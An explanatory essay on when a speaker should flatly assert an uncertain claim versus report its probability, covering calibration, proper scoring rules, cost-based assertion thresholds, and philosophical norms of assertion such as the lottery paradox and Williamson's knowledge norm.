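# When to Assert an Uncertain Claim and When to Report Its Probability

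## What is the difference between asserting a claim and reporting its probability?

Asserting a claim means presenting it as true, while reporting its probability means saying how likely it is, which a speaker can do while leaving open whether it is true. The difference hardly matters when the speaker is certain, but it matters a good deal when the speaker is only fairly sure.

Suppose a friend asks whether the pharmacy is open this Sunday, and the speaker thinks there's an 80% chance it is. The speaker could make a flat assertion, "It's open", which states the claim as true without qualification. They could report the probability by saying "There's an 80% chance it's open". They could hedge with "I think it's open", which weakens their commitment without saying by how much. Or they could abstain, by saying "I don't know" or nothing at all. The choice also depends on the speaker's assertion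 threshold, written t, which is the probability above which they will state a claim flatly. In this example, a speaker with t at 0.75 would say "It's open", while a speaker with t at 0.9 would give one of the other three replies.

The 80% is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Many people find such numbers arbitrary at first. In the essay *Credence*, Andrew Critch suggests finding the number by comparing bets. A speaker's credence that the pharmacy is open is about 80% if they would rather bet on that than on a roulette wheel that wins 79 times in 100, but would prefer a wheel that wins 81 times in 100. Because the speaker chooses between two bets rather than between sums of money, their wealth and taste for risk don't affect the result.

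A credence describes the speaker's confidence, while calibration is how well a whole set of credences matches the world. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid 1982) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other figures. One case can't test this, so an 80% credence that the pharmacy is open isn't shown to be wrong if the pharmacy turns out to be shut. Introspection is a poor test too, because Dawid proves that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Calibration therefore has to be judged from the record. People's records vary: Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated, while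 Critch mentions experiments in which people who called themselves 99% sure were right 40% of the time.

### One hundred claims at 80%

If a well-calibrated speaker is 80% confident in each of 100 claims, about 80 of the claims will be true and about 20 false. (If the claims are independent, the number of false ones will usually fall between 12 and 28.) A speaker who asserts all 100 without qualification will therefore say about 20 false things. Better calibration would not prevent this, because the speaker's 80% confidence was already right, and would have been too low if all 100 claims had been true.

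So the errors come from how the speaker turns credences into assertions. A speaker with the same credences but with t at 0.9 would state none of the 100 claims flatly, which avoids any false assertions but also leaves out the 80 true ones. Both speakers are perfectly calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The right value of t depends on how bad a false assertion is compared with a missed true one.

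Flat assertion also hurts the listener. If the speaker adds another 100 claims, held at 99%, and states all 200 flatly, about 21 will be false, about 20 of them among the claims held at 80%. The listener can't tell which claims those are. Someone who trusts all 200 equally will trust half of them too much and the other half too little. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes a 1993 passage in which the meteorologist Allan Murphy, with this loss in mind, called leaving uncertainty out of forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency". Murphy was writing about weather forecasts, where one statement serves many people with different things at stake, whereas a friend asking about a pharmacy may be happy with a one-word answer.

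### Why calibration is not enough for a good forecast

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, so a speaker should aim for more than calibration. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days in a town, and a forecaster announces a 20% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated because they match how often it rains, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who always gives the long-term frequency of rain, and treats calibration as a minimum requirement for good forecasts.

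A second forecaster studies the sky. Out of every 100 days, this forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain to the 20 that look wet and a 5% chance to the other 80. It rains on 16 of the wet-looking days and 4 of the others, so both probabilities are calibrated, and the total is 20 days of rain, as before. Unlike the first forecaster, the second has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens than to those where it doesn't.

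A forecaster can also discriminate without being calibrated. One who said 60% on the wet-looking days and 50% on the others would sort the days just as well but get both numbers wrong. This fault is easier to repair, because anyone with a long enough record can learn to read "60%" as 80% and "50%" as 5%. Relabelling doesn't help with the forecaster who says 20% every day, because that forecast is the same on wet-looking days as on the others.

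### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

Forecasters commonly measure both qualities at once with a score that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. In its modern form, the Brier score of one forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the speaker gives an 80% chance that the pharmacy is open, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is open and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is shut. Over the 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 false, the speaker's honest 80% gives an average score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.20 that either 100% or 60% on every claim would have given.

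That is no accident of the example. If a forecaster's real credence is q and the stated probability is p, the score the forecaster expects is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on what the forecaster says. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so stating anything other than their real credence makes the forecaster's expected score worse. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better by stating something other than their real credence, and strictly proper if they always expect to do worse by doing so. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition, in 1956.

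Some reasonable-looking rules fail the test. Suppose the penalty is the plain gap between p and y, without the square. A speaker with a credence of 80% who says "80%" expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, but saying "100%" lowers the expected penalty to 0.20. The speaker therefore does best by claiming certainty about everything more likely than not. Marking forecasts only as right or wrong, according to which side of 50% they fall on, is proper but not strictly proper, because 51% and 99% get the same mark and the forecaster has no reason to choose carefully between them.

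Brier (1950) worried about incentives of this kind in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Forecasters who knew how their office would mark them were "playing the system" and predicting something other than what they expected. Brier tried the new score on ten real rain forecasts. They averaged 0.19, against 0.42 for a forecaster who said 30% every time, which was the frequency of rain in that batch. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so both figures are twice what the modern formula gives.) Ten forecasts are only an illustration, but they show how forecasters can score better by telling one day from another.

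The example of the imaginary town shows where the credit comes from. The table adds a third forecaster, who sorts the days exactly as the second does but says only "it will rain" or "it will stay dry", which the scorer counts as 100% and 0%.

| Forecaster | 20 wet-looking days (rain on 16) | 80 dry-looking days (rain on 4) | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the yearly frequency | 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
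| Separates the days | 80% | 5% | Yes | 0.07 |
| Separates the days, speaks flatly | 100% | 0% | No | 0.08 |

The score of 0.16 measures how hard the town's weather is to predict for someone who knows only the yearly frequency. Discrimination lowers it by 0.09, and the miscalibration of flat speech raises it by 0.01. *Classifier Calibration*, a 2021 survey, traces this way of splitting the score to Sanders in 1963 and credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scores in general divide into a calibration part and a remainder. A forecaster can therefore have a good Brier score without being well calibrated. The flat speaker is miscalibrated but still scores better than the perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 20% every day.

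Scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize false certainty. Under the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who said 0% before it rained gets an infinite penalty, and the flat speaker drops from second place to last. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can disagree in this way about imperfect forecasters no matter how much data there is, so whoever picks the rule has to consider which mistakes matter.

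A real weather forecast can also be better than another at telling rainy days from dry ones and still score worse, because its probabilities are less well calibrated. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) compares day-ahead forecasts of rain at Niamey, in Niger, for July to September 2016. One came from the European weather centre's ensemble, a world-leading system that combines 52 forecasts, and another was a reference forecast based on past climate. According to the 2020 preprint, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, discrimination lowered the ensemble's Brier score by 0.044 and the reference forecast's by 0.032. But miscalibration raised the ensemble's score by 0.066 and the reference forecast's by only 0.022, so the ensemble had the worse score overall, 0.266 against 0.234. A statistical model built purely from data had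 better discrimination and calibration than both, and scored 0.206. These results cover one rainy season in one city, in a region where rain is especially hard to forecast, so they can't be used to rank the systems in general.

However, a proper score can only settle which number to report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest, but a careful, honest speaker may still not know whether to say "It's open". The table's score for flat assertions depends on treating "it will rain" as a probability of 100%, which few people who say it mean. Someone has to decide what a flat assertion commits the speaker to before anyone can score it, and the mathematics of scoring doesn't determine that.

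### Likelihood, evidence and the right to assert

Three questions about the pharmacy are easy to confuse: how likely it is to be open, how much evidence supports that probability, and whether the speaker may claim to know that it is open. The discussion of calibration and scores so far concerns the first question.

The amount of evidence behind a probability is its evidential weight. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced the idea in 1921, in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability*. Keynes observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight, because it gives the conclusion a more substantial basis. Suppose one speaker has tried the pharmacy on five Sundays and found it open on four, and another has tried it on 100 Sundays and found it open on 80. Both say there is an 80% chance it will be open next Sunday. If it is shut that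 day and they go by the observed frequency, the first speaker's estimate drops to 67% and the second's to 79%.

Keynes said he was unsure how much the weight of arguments mattered, and a century later it still has no agreed measure, as Peden (2018) notes in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*. The term can also mislead. Peden points out that lawyers who speak of the "weight of evidence" typically mean the balance of evidence for and against guilt, which is closer to the probability than to what Keynes meant.

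If the 80% is calibrated, about 20 of the 100 claims are false, whatever the weight of evidence behind each. But weight often affects whether the speaker should say anything yet. Critch contrasts a 50% credence that a coin will land heads, which no further inquiry will change before the toss, with a 50% credence that Joe is at a party, which a phone call to him will change to 10% or 90%. When one call could change a thinly supported 80% to 5% or 99%, the sensible reply to the friend may be "let me check".

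Knowing both the probability and its weight doesn't settle whether a speaker can properly say "It's open." Suppose the speaker has the same evidence and the same 80% credence whether the friend wants toothpaste or needs an inhaler and has time to reach only one pharmacy. The flat answer seems harmless in the first case and reckless in the second. One explanation is that assertion requires a higher credence when an error would do more harm. Another is that flat assertion requires knowledge, which the speaker never had. On that view, "It's open" was improper in both cases but is easy to forgive when the stakes are low.

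## How do the costs of error set a threshold for asserting?

If a flat assertion needs a higher credence when a mistake would do more harm, the size of the harm should determine how much higher. Suppose a right assertion earns 1 point, silence earns 0, and a wrong assertion loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If L is 3, one wrong assertion cancels three right ones.

A speaker with credence p who asserts the claim has a probability p of earning 1 and a probability 1 − p of losing L. The expected score is therefore

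p − (1 − p)L.

Silence earns 0, so asserting pays exactly when this expression is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the assertion threshold, t. The table gives t for four penalties, and the total score of a calibrated speaker who is 80% confident in each of 100 claims and states them all without hedging.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Score for asserting all 100 claims |
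|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 80 − 180 = −100 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 80 − 1,980 = −1,900 |

The penalty rises much faster than the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 means treating a mistake as 11 times worse. Solving the formula for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so someone who flatly states anything they think more than 80% likely is treating a false statement as four times as bad as a true one is good. However large L is, t stays below 1, so on this account some probability short of certainty is always enough to assert a claim. People who think assertion requires knowledge reject that conclusion.

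### Paying for silence, and Chow's rule

An examiner can get the same behavior without deducting marks, by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for a blank. Answering then earns p on average and a blank earns t, so a candidate should answer exactly when p is above t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the conversion between the two schemes in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Subtracting t from every mark and dividing by 1 − t turns 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is −L. Shifting and rescaling every mark the same way doesn't change which choice has the highest expected score, so deducting 3 marks for an error is equivalent to giving three-quarters of a mark for a blank. Kalai and colleagues, who want tests of language models to state their penalties, mostly use the version with credit for blanks because the incentive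 is easier to see.

The threshold rule is much older. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked it out for machines that sort patterns into classes and can "reject" a doubtful case by declining to classify it. The machine classifies a case only if the probability of its most likely class meets a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections, and Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. To see why, suppose that raising t from 0.80 to 0.81 makes a calibrated speaker withhold 50 claims. Each had a probability of about 0.80, so we can estimate that about 10 were false without checking them.

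Silence isn't always free, as the point scheme assumed. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, write Chow's threshold in terms of three costs, which gives the largest chance of error worth accepting:

(cost of silence − cost of a right answer) / (cost of a wrong answer − cost of a right answer).

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and silence scores 0, the highest acceptable chance of error is 1/(1 + L). This equals 1 − t, where t is the minimum confidence needed to assert. When L is 9, the speaker can accept a 10% chance of error. If silence would lose 2 points because a friend would go without their medicine, the acceptable chance of error rises to 30% and t falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

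The speaker can also deny the claim. If L is 3 and there is no penalty for silence, they should say "It's open" when the probability that it's open is above 0.75, "It's shut" when that probability is below 0.25, and nothing in between. The two mistakes may not be equally bad, since sending someone to a closed pharmacy wastes a trip, while wrongly telling them it's shut may leave them without an inhaler. Each answer then needs its own penalty and threshold.

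To apply the rule, a speaker only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because the decision is the same. But a speaker who misjudges which side of the threshold the probability is on will make the wrong decision. When L is 9, someone who is 95% confident expects to gain half a point by asserting. If such claims are true only 80% of the time, each assertion loses a point on average.

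### One speaker and two listeners

The derivation treats L as the speaker's own penalty, but most of the harm from a wrong answer usually falls on the person who acts on it. Listeners also have thresholds for acting. Levinstein (2017) works one out in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* for Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, her loss is 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, her loss is 4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If x is the probability of rain, her expected loss is 2 − x with the umbrella and 4x without it, so she should take it when x is above 2/5, even if rain is less likely than not, as at 45%.

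Suppose two people ask about the pharmacy, and the speaker thinks there's an 80% chance it's open. Ben wants toothpaste and should go if the probability is above 0.6. Carla needs an inhaler, has time to reach only one pharmacy, and knows of another that is farther away but certainly open. She should try the near one only if the probability is above 0.95. If each gains 1 point from finding it open, a wasted trip loses Ben 1.5 points and Carla 19.

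| What the speaker says | Ben's expected score | Carla's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "It's open", and both go | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 19 = −3 |
| Nothing, and neither goes | 0 | 0 |
| "There's an 80% chance it's open" | Goes: 0.5 | Uses the other pharmacy: 0 |

Ben should go and Carla shouldn't, but no flat statement would lead them both to the right choice if they both believed it. Saying "It's shut" is no better than saying nothing. If the speaker gives the probability, Ben and Carla can each make the right choice, and the speaker doesn't need to know why they asked.

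Carla can avoid the bad trips by discounting what the speaker says, but she can't recover the information that the speaker left out. Suppose she knows that the speaker flatly states everything they think at least 80% likely, and that half of those statements have an 80% chance of being true and half a 99% chance. Overall, 89.5% of them are true, which is below Carla's threshold. She therefore has to ignore them all, including the 99% ones, each of which would have been worth 0.8 points to her.

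Listeners can even do worse by believing a fairly accurate speaker than by ignoring them. In an example from *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), an event happens on half of all days, and a forecaster who says "yes" or "no" each day is right 80% of the time. A listener must bet every day. Betting that the event will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, while betting against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9, so betting on the event is better whenever its probability is above 0.1. A listener who believes the forecaster earns 0.3 a day on average, while one who ignores the forecaster and always bets on the event earns 0.4. Yet the forecaster has a better Brier score than someone who says "50%" every day, 0.20 against 0.25. If the forecaster had said "80%" and "20%" instead of "yes" and "no", the listener would have bet on the event every day and also earned 0.4.

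Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a general guarantee for listeners whose gains and losses are bounded. A listener who acts on the forecaster's numbers may do worse than someone who knows only how often the event happens, but by no more than a small multiple of the forecaster's calibration error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the listener does as well on average as the numbers implied, and no other rule for acting on those numbers would have done better. Both benefits hold even for the uninformative forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every morning.

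### Why a proper score covers every threshold

The two listeners also help explain what a proper score measures. Suppose a listener with threshold θ acts when the stated probability is above θ. Their penalty is θ if they act and the event doesn't happen, 1 − θ if they don't act and it does, and zero otherwise. Carla's penalties are 0.95 for a wasted trip and 0.05 for a missed chance, the same 19-to-1 ratio as her costs.

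The points for asserting have the same structure. A false assertion loses L points, and silence about a true claim forgoes 1 point. Dividing both by 1 + L gives t and 1 − t, the penalties for a listener whose threshold is t. Moon (2026) notes this connection between the scoring of abstentions and the theory of proper scores in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that adding up these charges over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with any choice of weight for each threshold, gives a proper score for yes-or-no events. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for such events can be built this way. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace the idea back to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

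The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. Suppose the speaker says there's an 80% chance that the pharmacy is open. If it is open, the only listeners who chose badly are those with thresholds above 0.8, who stayed away. Their charges add up to

∫ 2(1 − θ) dθ from 0.8 to 1 = 0.2² = 0.04.

If it's shut, the listeners with thresholds below 0.8 made a wasted trip, and their charges add up to

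∫ 2θ dθ from 0 to 0.8 = 0.8² = 0.64.

These are the Brier scores for an 80% forecast. So the Brier score is the total harm to an imaginary crowd of listeners whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Other scores weight the thresholds differently. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1, so it penalizes false certainty heavily. The spherical score, another strictly proper rule, gives most weight to thresholds near 0.5. Levinstein argues that the right score depends on the decisions a person expects to face. For someone insuring a house, a 1% chance of fire is very different from a 0.01% chance, so small probabilities need a lot of weight. But one in a million and one in ten million lead to the same decision, so the logarithmic score isn't a perfect fit even there.

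A speaker who reports their real credence minimizes their expected penalty with each of these listeners. An honest number is therefore the speaker's best report for Ben, Carla and anyone else, even if the speaker doesn't know their thresholds. A flat assertion applies one threshold to everyone, so it suits listeners who share that threshold and may mislead the others.

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) examines thunderstorm forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. The Bureau sends emergency services an outlook with three categories: "nil" for chances below about 10%, "possible" for 10% to 30%, and "likely" above that. It also publishes probabilities, which meteorologists produce by adjusting an automated forecast. In the summer of 2022–23, they regularly kept their probabilities just under 30%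 to match a "possible" outlook. In day-ahead forecasts for the seas north of Australia, the adjusted probabilities served users whose thresholds for acting were between 30% and 53% better than the automated ones did, partly because the automated ones were generally too high. But they served users with thresholds between 22% and 29% worse, because the meteorologists had fitted them to a category boundary that those users did not share.

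### The case for saying it flatly

A probability is worth hearing only if it could change what the listener does. Ben goes to the pharmacy whether he hears "It's open" or "There's an 80% chance it's open", so the number is a small distraction for him. When the speaker is 99% sure, a listener whose error penalty is below 99 would act the same with or without the number. Most of what people say to each other in a day falls into this category. Attaching a probability to all of it would tire listeners and make the few numbers that mattered easy to miss. Ehm and colleagues describe a broad consensus that forecasts should give probabilities, but accept that many settings still require a single figure for decision-making, tradition, reporting requirements or ease of communication.

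Listeners also misread numbers. When the Australian Bureau of Meteorology gives a 30% chance of a thunderstorm, it means a 30% chance of at least one lightning strike within 10 kilometers of a given point during a particular 24 hours. Someone who takes the 30% as the chance of a storm overhead during a picnic will overestimate the risk, however well calibrated the forecast is. A flat statement such as "There'll be a storm" can also be vague about the event, but a precise figure makes it easier to forget to ask which event it refers to.

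Giving a probability also leaves the decision to the listener, who may know less than the speaker about how much harm a mistake would do. The capacity sign in an elevator gives a limit instead of the probability that the cable will hold 14 people. The engineers know more than the passengers about how elevators fail, and nearly all passengers would want the same high threshold if they thought about it, so the sign fixes one threshold for everyone.

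This is a good argument when listeners have similar costs, as elevator passengers do, but Ben's and Carla's costs differ. An expert who worries about how people will use a number can add advice to it: "There's an 80% chance it's open, so try the other one if you can't risk a wasted trip." That takes longer to say, but it helps Carla as much as a flat recommendation would, without keeping Ben at home.

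The case for numbers also weakens if the speaker is badly calibrated. According to *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), calibration matters most near the point where the listener would switch actions. If the speaker says 96% when the true figure is 90%, Ben is unaffected but Carla goes to the wrong pharmacy. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), listeners who know that a forecaster's calibration is imperfect allow for every probability consistent with the forecast and with what they know of its reliability. If Carla knows that this speaker's "96%" could mean anything from 90% to 99%, she has good reason to use the other pharmacy.

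### When the speaker doesn't know the listener's costs

The simplest solution is to ask the friend what they need, which is quick and may reveal that they are in Carla's position. If asking isn't possible, reporting the probability is safest, because only that reply doesn't depend on a guess about the listener's costs.

Sometimes the speaker has to make one flat statement to everyone or none, as with a sign on a door. If the audience will act on the statement, and a true one is worth the same to everyone, the speaker should average the listeners' error penalties and put the result into the formula. For Ben and Carla the average penalty is (1.5 + 19)/2 = 10.25, which gives a threshold of about 0.91, so at 80% the speaker should say nothing. Averaging their two thresholds instead would give 0.775 and lead the speaker to say "It's open", at a combined expected loss of 2.5 points. Even averaging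 the penalties leaves one of them worse off. At 80%, Ben misses the half point he would have gained on average by going, and at 93% the speaker should say "It's open" even though Carla then loses 0.4 points on average.

The same calculation works for a single listener whose needs are unknown, and a small chance of serious harm can raise the threshold a lot. Suppose there's a 90% chance that the friend's error penalty is 1 and a 10% chance that it's 99. The expected penalty is 10.8, so the threshold is about 0.92. It would be 0.5 if the speaker were sure the penalty was 1.

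Guan and colleagues say the costs of error are usually unknown in practice, so they don't estimate them. Instead, they cap the share of cases that a classifier may leave undecided, with separate caps for positive and negative cases. A hospital could then leave a smaller share of sick patients than of healthy ones without a diagnosis. A speaker could similarly decide to stay silent on at most half of what people ask. Given 100 claims with an 80% chance of being true and 100 with a 99% chance, the speaker would assert only the 99% claims, which is also the right policy for any penalty between 4 and 99. But if all 200 claims had an 80% chance, the speaker would have to assert 100 of them, however much harm the 20 or so false ones might do.

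Institutions that must give the same kind of verdict many times can't negotiate a threshold with each person affected. Before a particular defendant arrives, a court needs some view of how bad it is to convict an innocent person. Scientists who accept a hypothesis also make a value judgement about mistakes that would mostly harm other people.

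## Can high probability alone entitle someone to assert a claim as known?

However large the error penalty, the points scheme favors a flat assertion at some probability short of certainty. Lottery tickets are the standard test of that idea. Suppose a fair lottery has sold ten million tickets, and the organizers have drawn the winner but not announced it. Someone with one ticket can be 99.99999% sure that it lost, which is high enough for a flat assertion at any penalty below 9,999,999. Yet many people feel that the holder shouldn't say "My ticket lost" before hearing the result, and that saying "I know my ticket lost" would be worse.

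If they are right, high probability alone isn't enough for knowledge. It may still be enough for a flat assertion, because philosophers disagree about whether speakers must know what they assert.

### The Lockean thesis and the lottery paradox

The simplest link between credence and belief is the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke. According to this thesis, a person rationally believes a claim exactly when their rational credence in it is above some threshold. Many philosophers think of believing as a kind of inner asserting, so objections to a threshold for belief tend to apply to thresholds for assertion too.

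Henry Kyburg described such a problem in the 1960s. Suppose a rational person believes any claim in which their credence is above a threshold of 0.99, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Their credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so they believe it will lose. For the same reason, they believe that each of the other tickets will lose. Putting these beliefs together, they conclude that every ticket will lose, although they are certain that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it arises for any threshold t below 1 when the lottery has more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. That number is 100 for a threshold of 0.99 and 10,000 for a threshold of 0.9999.

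The argument assumes that a credence above the threshold is enough for rational belief, that someone who rationally believes several claims may believe their conjunction (the single claim that they are all true), and that nobody can rationally believe a contradiction. At least one of these assumptions must be false.

David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox creates a similar problem without a lottery. Suppose a historian has checked each of the 300 claims in her book and is 99% sure of each one. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a threshold of 0.9, she should believe every claim in the book and also that at least one of them is false, as authors often admit in their prefaces.

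One response is to deny that a high credence is enough for belief when it rests on odds alone. The person with the lottery ticket would then have a credence of 0.999 that it will lose, but no belief either way. This gives up the Lockean thesis and solves the lottery paradox, but not the preface paradox, because the historian's evidence comes from letters and archives, not from odds alone. Requiring a credence of 1 would solve both, but it would rule out belief without certainty, so hardly anyone would believe that their car is where they parked it. A Lockean can't accept the contradiction, because their credence that every ticket will lose is 0.

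The remaining response is to limit how freely people can combine their beliefs. Hill and Schechter take this approach in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, because conjunctions accumulate risk. If two claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true can be as low as 0.8. Hill and Schechter are answering an argument by John Hawthorne. Suppose ticket 1,000 in a 1,000-ticket lottery is going to win, and a person can know from the odds that ticket 1 will lose. The person has equally good evidence about tickets 2 to 999, so they know that those will lose too. If they can combine what they know, they can work out that ticket 1,000 will win. That is absurd, since for all the person can tell, ticket 1,000 is as likely to lose as any other. Hawthorne concludes that the person never knew ticket 1 would lose. Hill and Schechter conclude instead that a person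 can know each of several claims without being able to know their conjunction. They are inclined to think that people can know a ticket will lose, so on their view high probability can sometimes be enough for knowledge.

Under the points scheme, the best policy can also be to assert every part of a conjunction but not the conjunction itself. With an error penalty of 99, a speaker who says of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose earns 999 points and loses 99, for a total of 900. A speaker who says "All 1,000 tickets will lose" is certain to lose 99. Asserting only the parts is consistent as a way to earn points, but a listener who believes all 1,000 statements and combines them will conclude that nobody wins. To avoid this, the listener has to remember that each statement had a small risk of being false, which a flat assertion doesn't mention.

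### Williamson's knowledge norm

A norm of assertion is a rule about what state of mind or evidence a speaker needs to assert something properly. In 1996 Timothy Williamson proposed the most influential one, that speakers must assert only what they know. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Williamson sees this rule as part of what makes an utterance an assertion, much as the rules of chess make chess the game it is. Asserting without knowledge is like giving an order without the authority to do so. Someone who is 80% sure that the pharmacy is open therefore breaks the rule by saying "It's open", even if they are right.

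Williamson's first piece of evidence is the lottery ticket. "My ticket lost" sounds wrong before the announcement even though it is almost certainly true, and Williamson explains this by saying that bare odds don't give the holder knowledge. The probability can't be what's missing. Suppose a newspaper prints the wrong winning number once in every 100,000 draws. Someone who reads there that ticket 52 won can say "Ticket 52 won" without raising an eyebrow, although this statement is 100 times more likely to be false than "My ticket lost" was in the lottery with ten million tickets. What the reader has and the ticket holder lacks is a report of the result. (Courts are similarly wary of purely statistical evidence.)

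The knowledge norm also explains an oddity that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true if said by someone who has never met a dog. To know the whole sentence, a speaker would have to know both halves. But if they know that dogs bark, the second half is false, so they can't know it. Nobody can know a sentence of this form, so under the knowledge norm nobody may assert one. A rule that required only truth wouldn't explain the oddity, because the sentence can be true.

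The remaining evidence comes from how people challenge assertions and how they decline to make them. "How do you know?" is a natural reply to "The pharmacy's open", even though the speaker said nothing about knowing. "You don't know that!" is a stronger challenge, and a speaker who responds "Well, I think it's open" has retreated to a weaker claim. People who feel unable to answer "Is it open?" say "I don't know", although the question was about the pharmacy. These responses make sense if people expect speakers to know what they assert.

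These patterns are real, but they don't show that it is wrong to assert something without knowing it. *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (Graham, 2023) distinguishes presenting oneself as knowing something from being obliged to know it. People who walk into a shop present themselves as interested in buying, but no rule forbids them to browse. "How do you know?" may also be just a request for reasons. Listeners who are given excellent reasons don't normally go on to ask how the speaker knows.

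Even knowing a claim may not entitle someone to assert it. Jennifer Lackey describes an oncologist who learns from a colleague, moments before seeing a patient, that the patient has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist hasn't seen the test results and knows nothing else about the case. Lackey thinks the oncologist knows the diagnosis but shouldn't yet assert it to the patient, who expects an expert to speak from their own understanding of the evidence.

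### Weaker norms, or none

Most critics of the knowledge norm think it is too strict. According to Hill and Schechter, people don't usually criticize a speaker who had good reason to believe a claim that turned out false. Matt Weiner proposes that speakers need only say what is true. Igor Douven, Lackey and Jonathan Kvanvig defend versions of the view that the claim must be justified or reasonable to believe, and Kent Bach requires only that the speaker believe it.

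| What the speaker needs | "My ticket lost", said on the odds alone, and true | A well-supported statement that turns out false | A hunch that the speaker believes, and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not allowed, if odds can't give knowledge | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Truth | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Justified belief | Allowed, if odds can justify belief | Allowed | Not allowed |
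| Belief | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Each of the weaker norms needs another explanation of why "My ticket lost" sounds wrong. A defender of the truth norm can say that the remark misleads people by suggesting that the speaker has heard the result. Supporters of the knowledge norm have to explain why the well-supported false statement seems fine. They usually say that the speaker broke the rule but has the excuse of reasonably believing that they knew, like a driver who speeds because of a faulty speedometer.

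Assertion may instead have no special rule of its own. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, argues that a sincere assertion is an action based on a belief, and that people shouldn't act on beliefs that are badly supported or otherwise faulty. Someone who says "My ticket lost" on the odds alone would then be making the same kind of mistake as someone who throws the ticket away on the odds alone. This view removes the analogy with chess but doesn't settle the disagreement about thresholds. As Greenberg accepts, philosophers would still have to decide what makes a belief too faulty to act on, and they could give the same answers as before: that it is false, unjustified or not knowledge.

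### The case that assertion is weak

Even the justified-belief norm may be too strict. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that people can properly assert things they don't know, and even things they think are probably false.

Their argument builds on a 2016 paper by John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre, who claimed that belief is weak. Suppose John is bringing takeout to Liam's house. Liam thinks there's a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. If someone asks Liam what he thinks John will bring, he can naturally answer, "I think he'll bring Indian." Or suppose Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. "I think Claire will win" also sounds reasonable, although there is a 75% chance that she won't.

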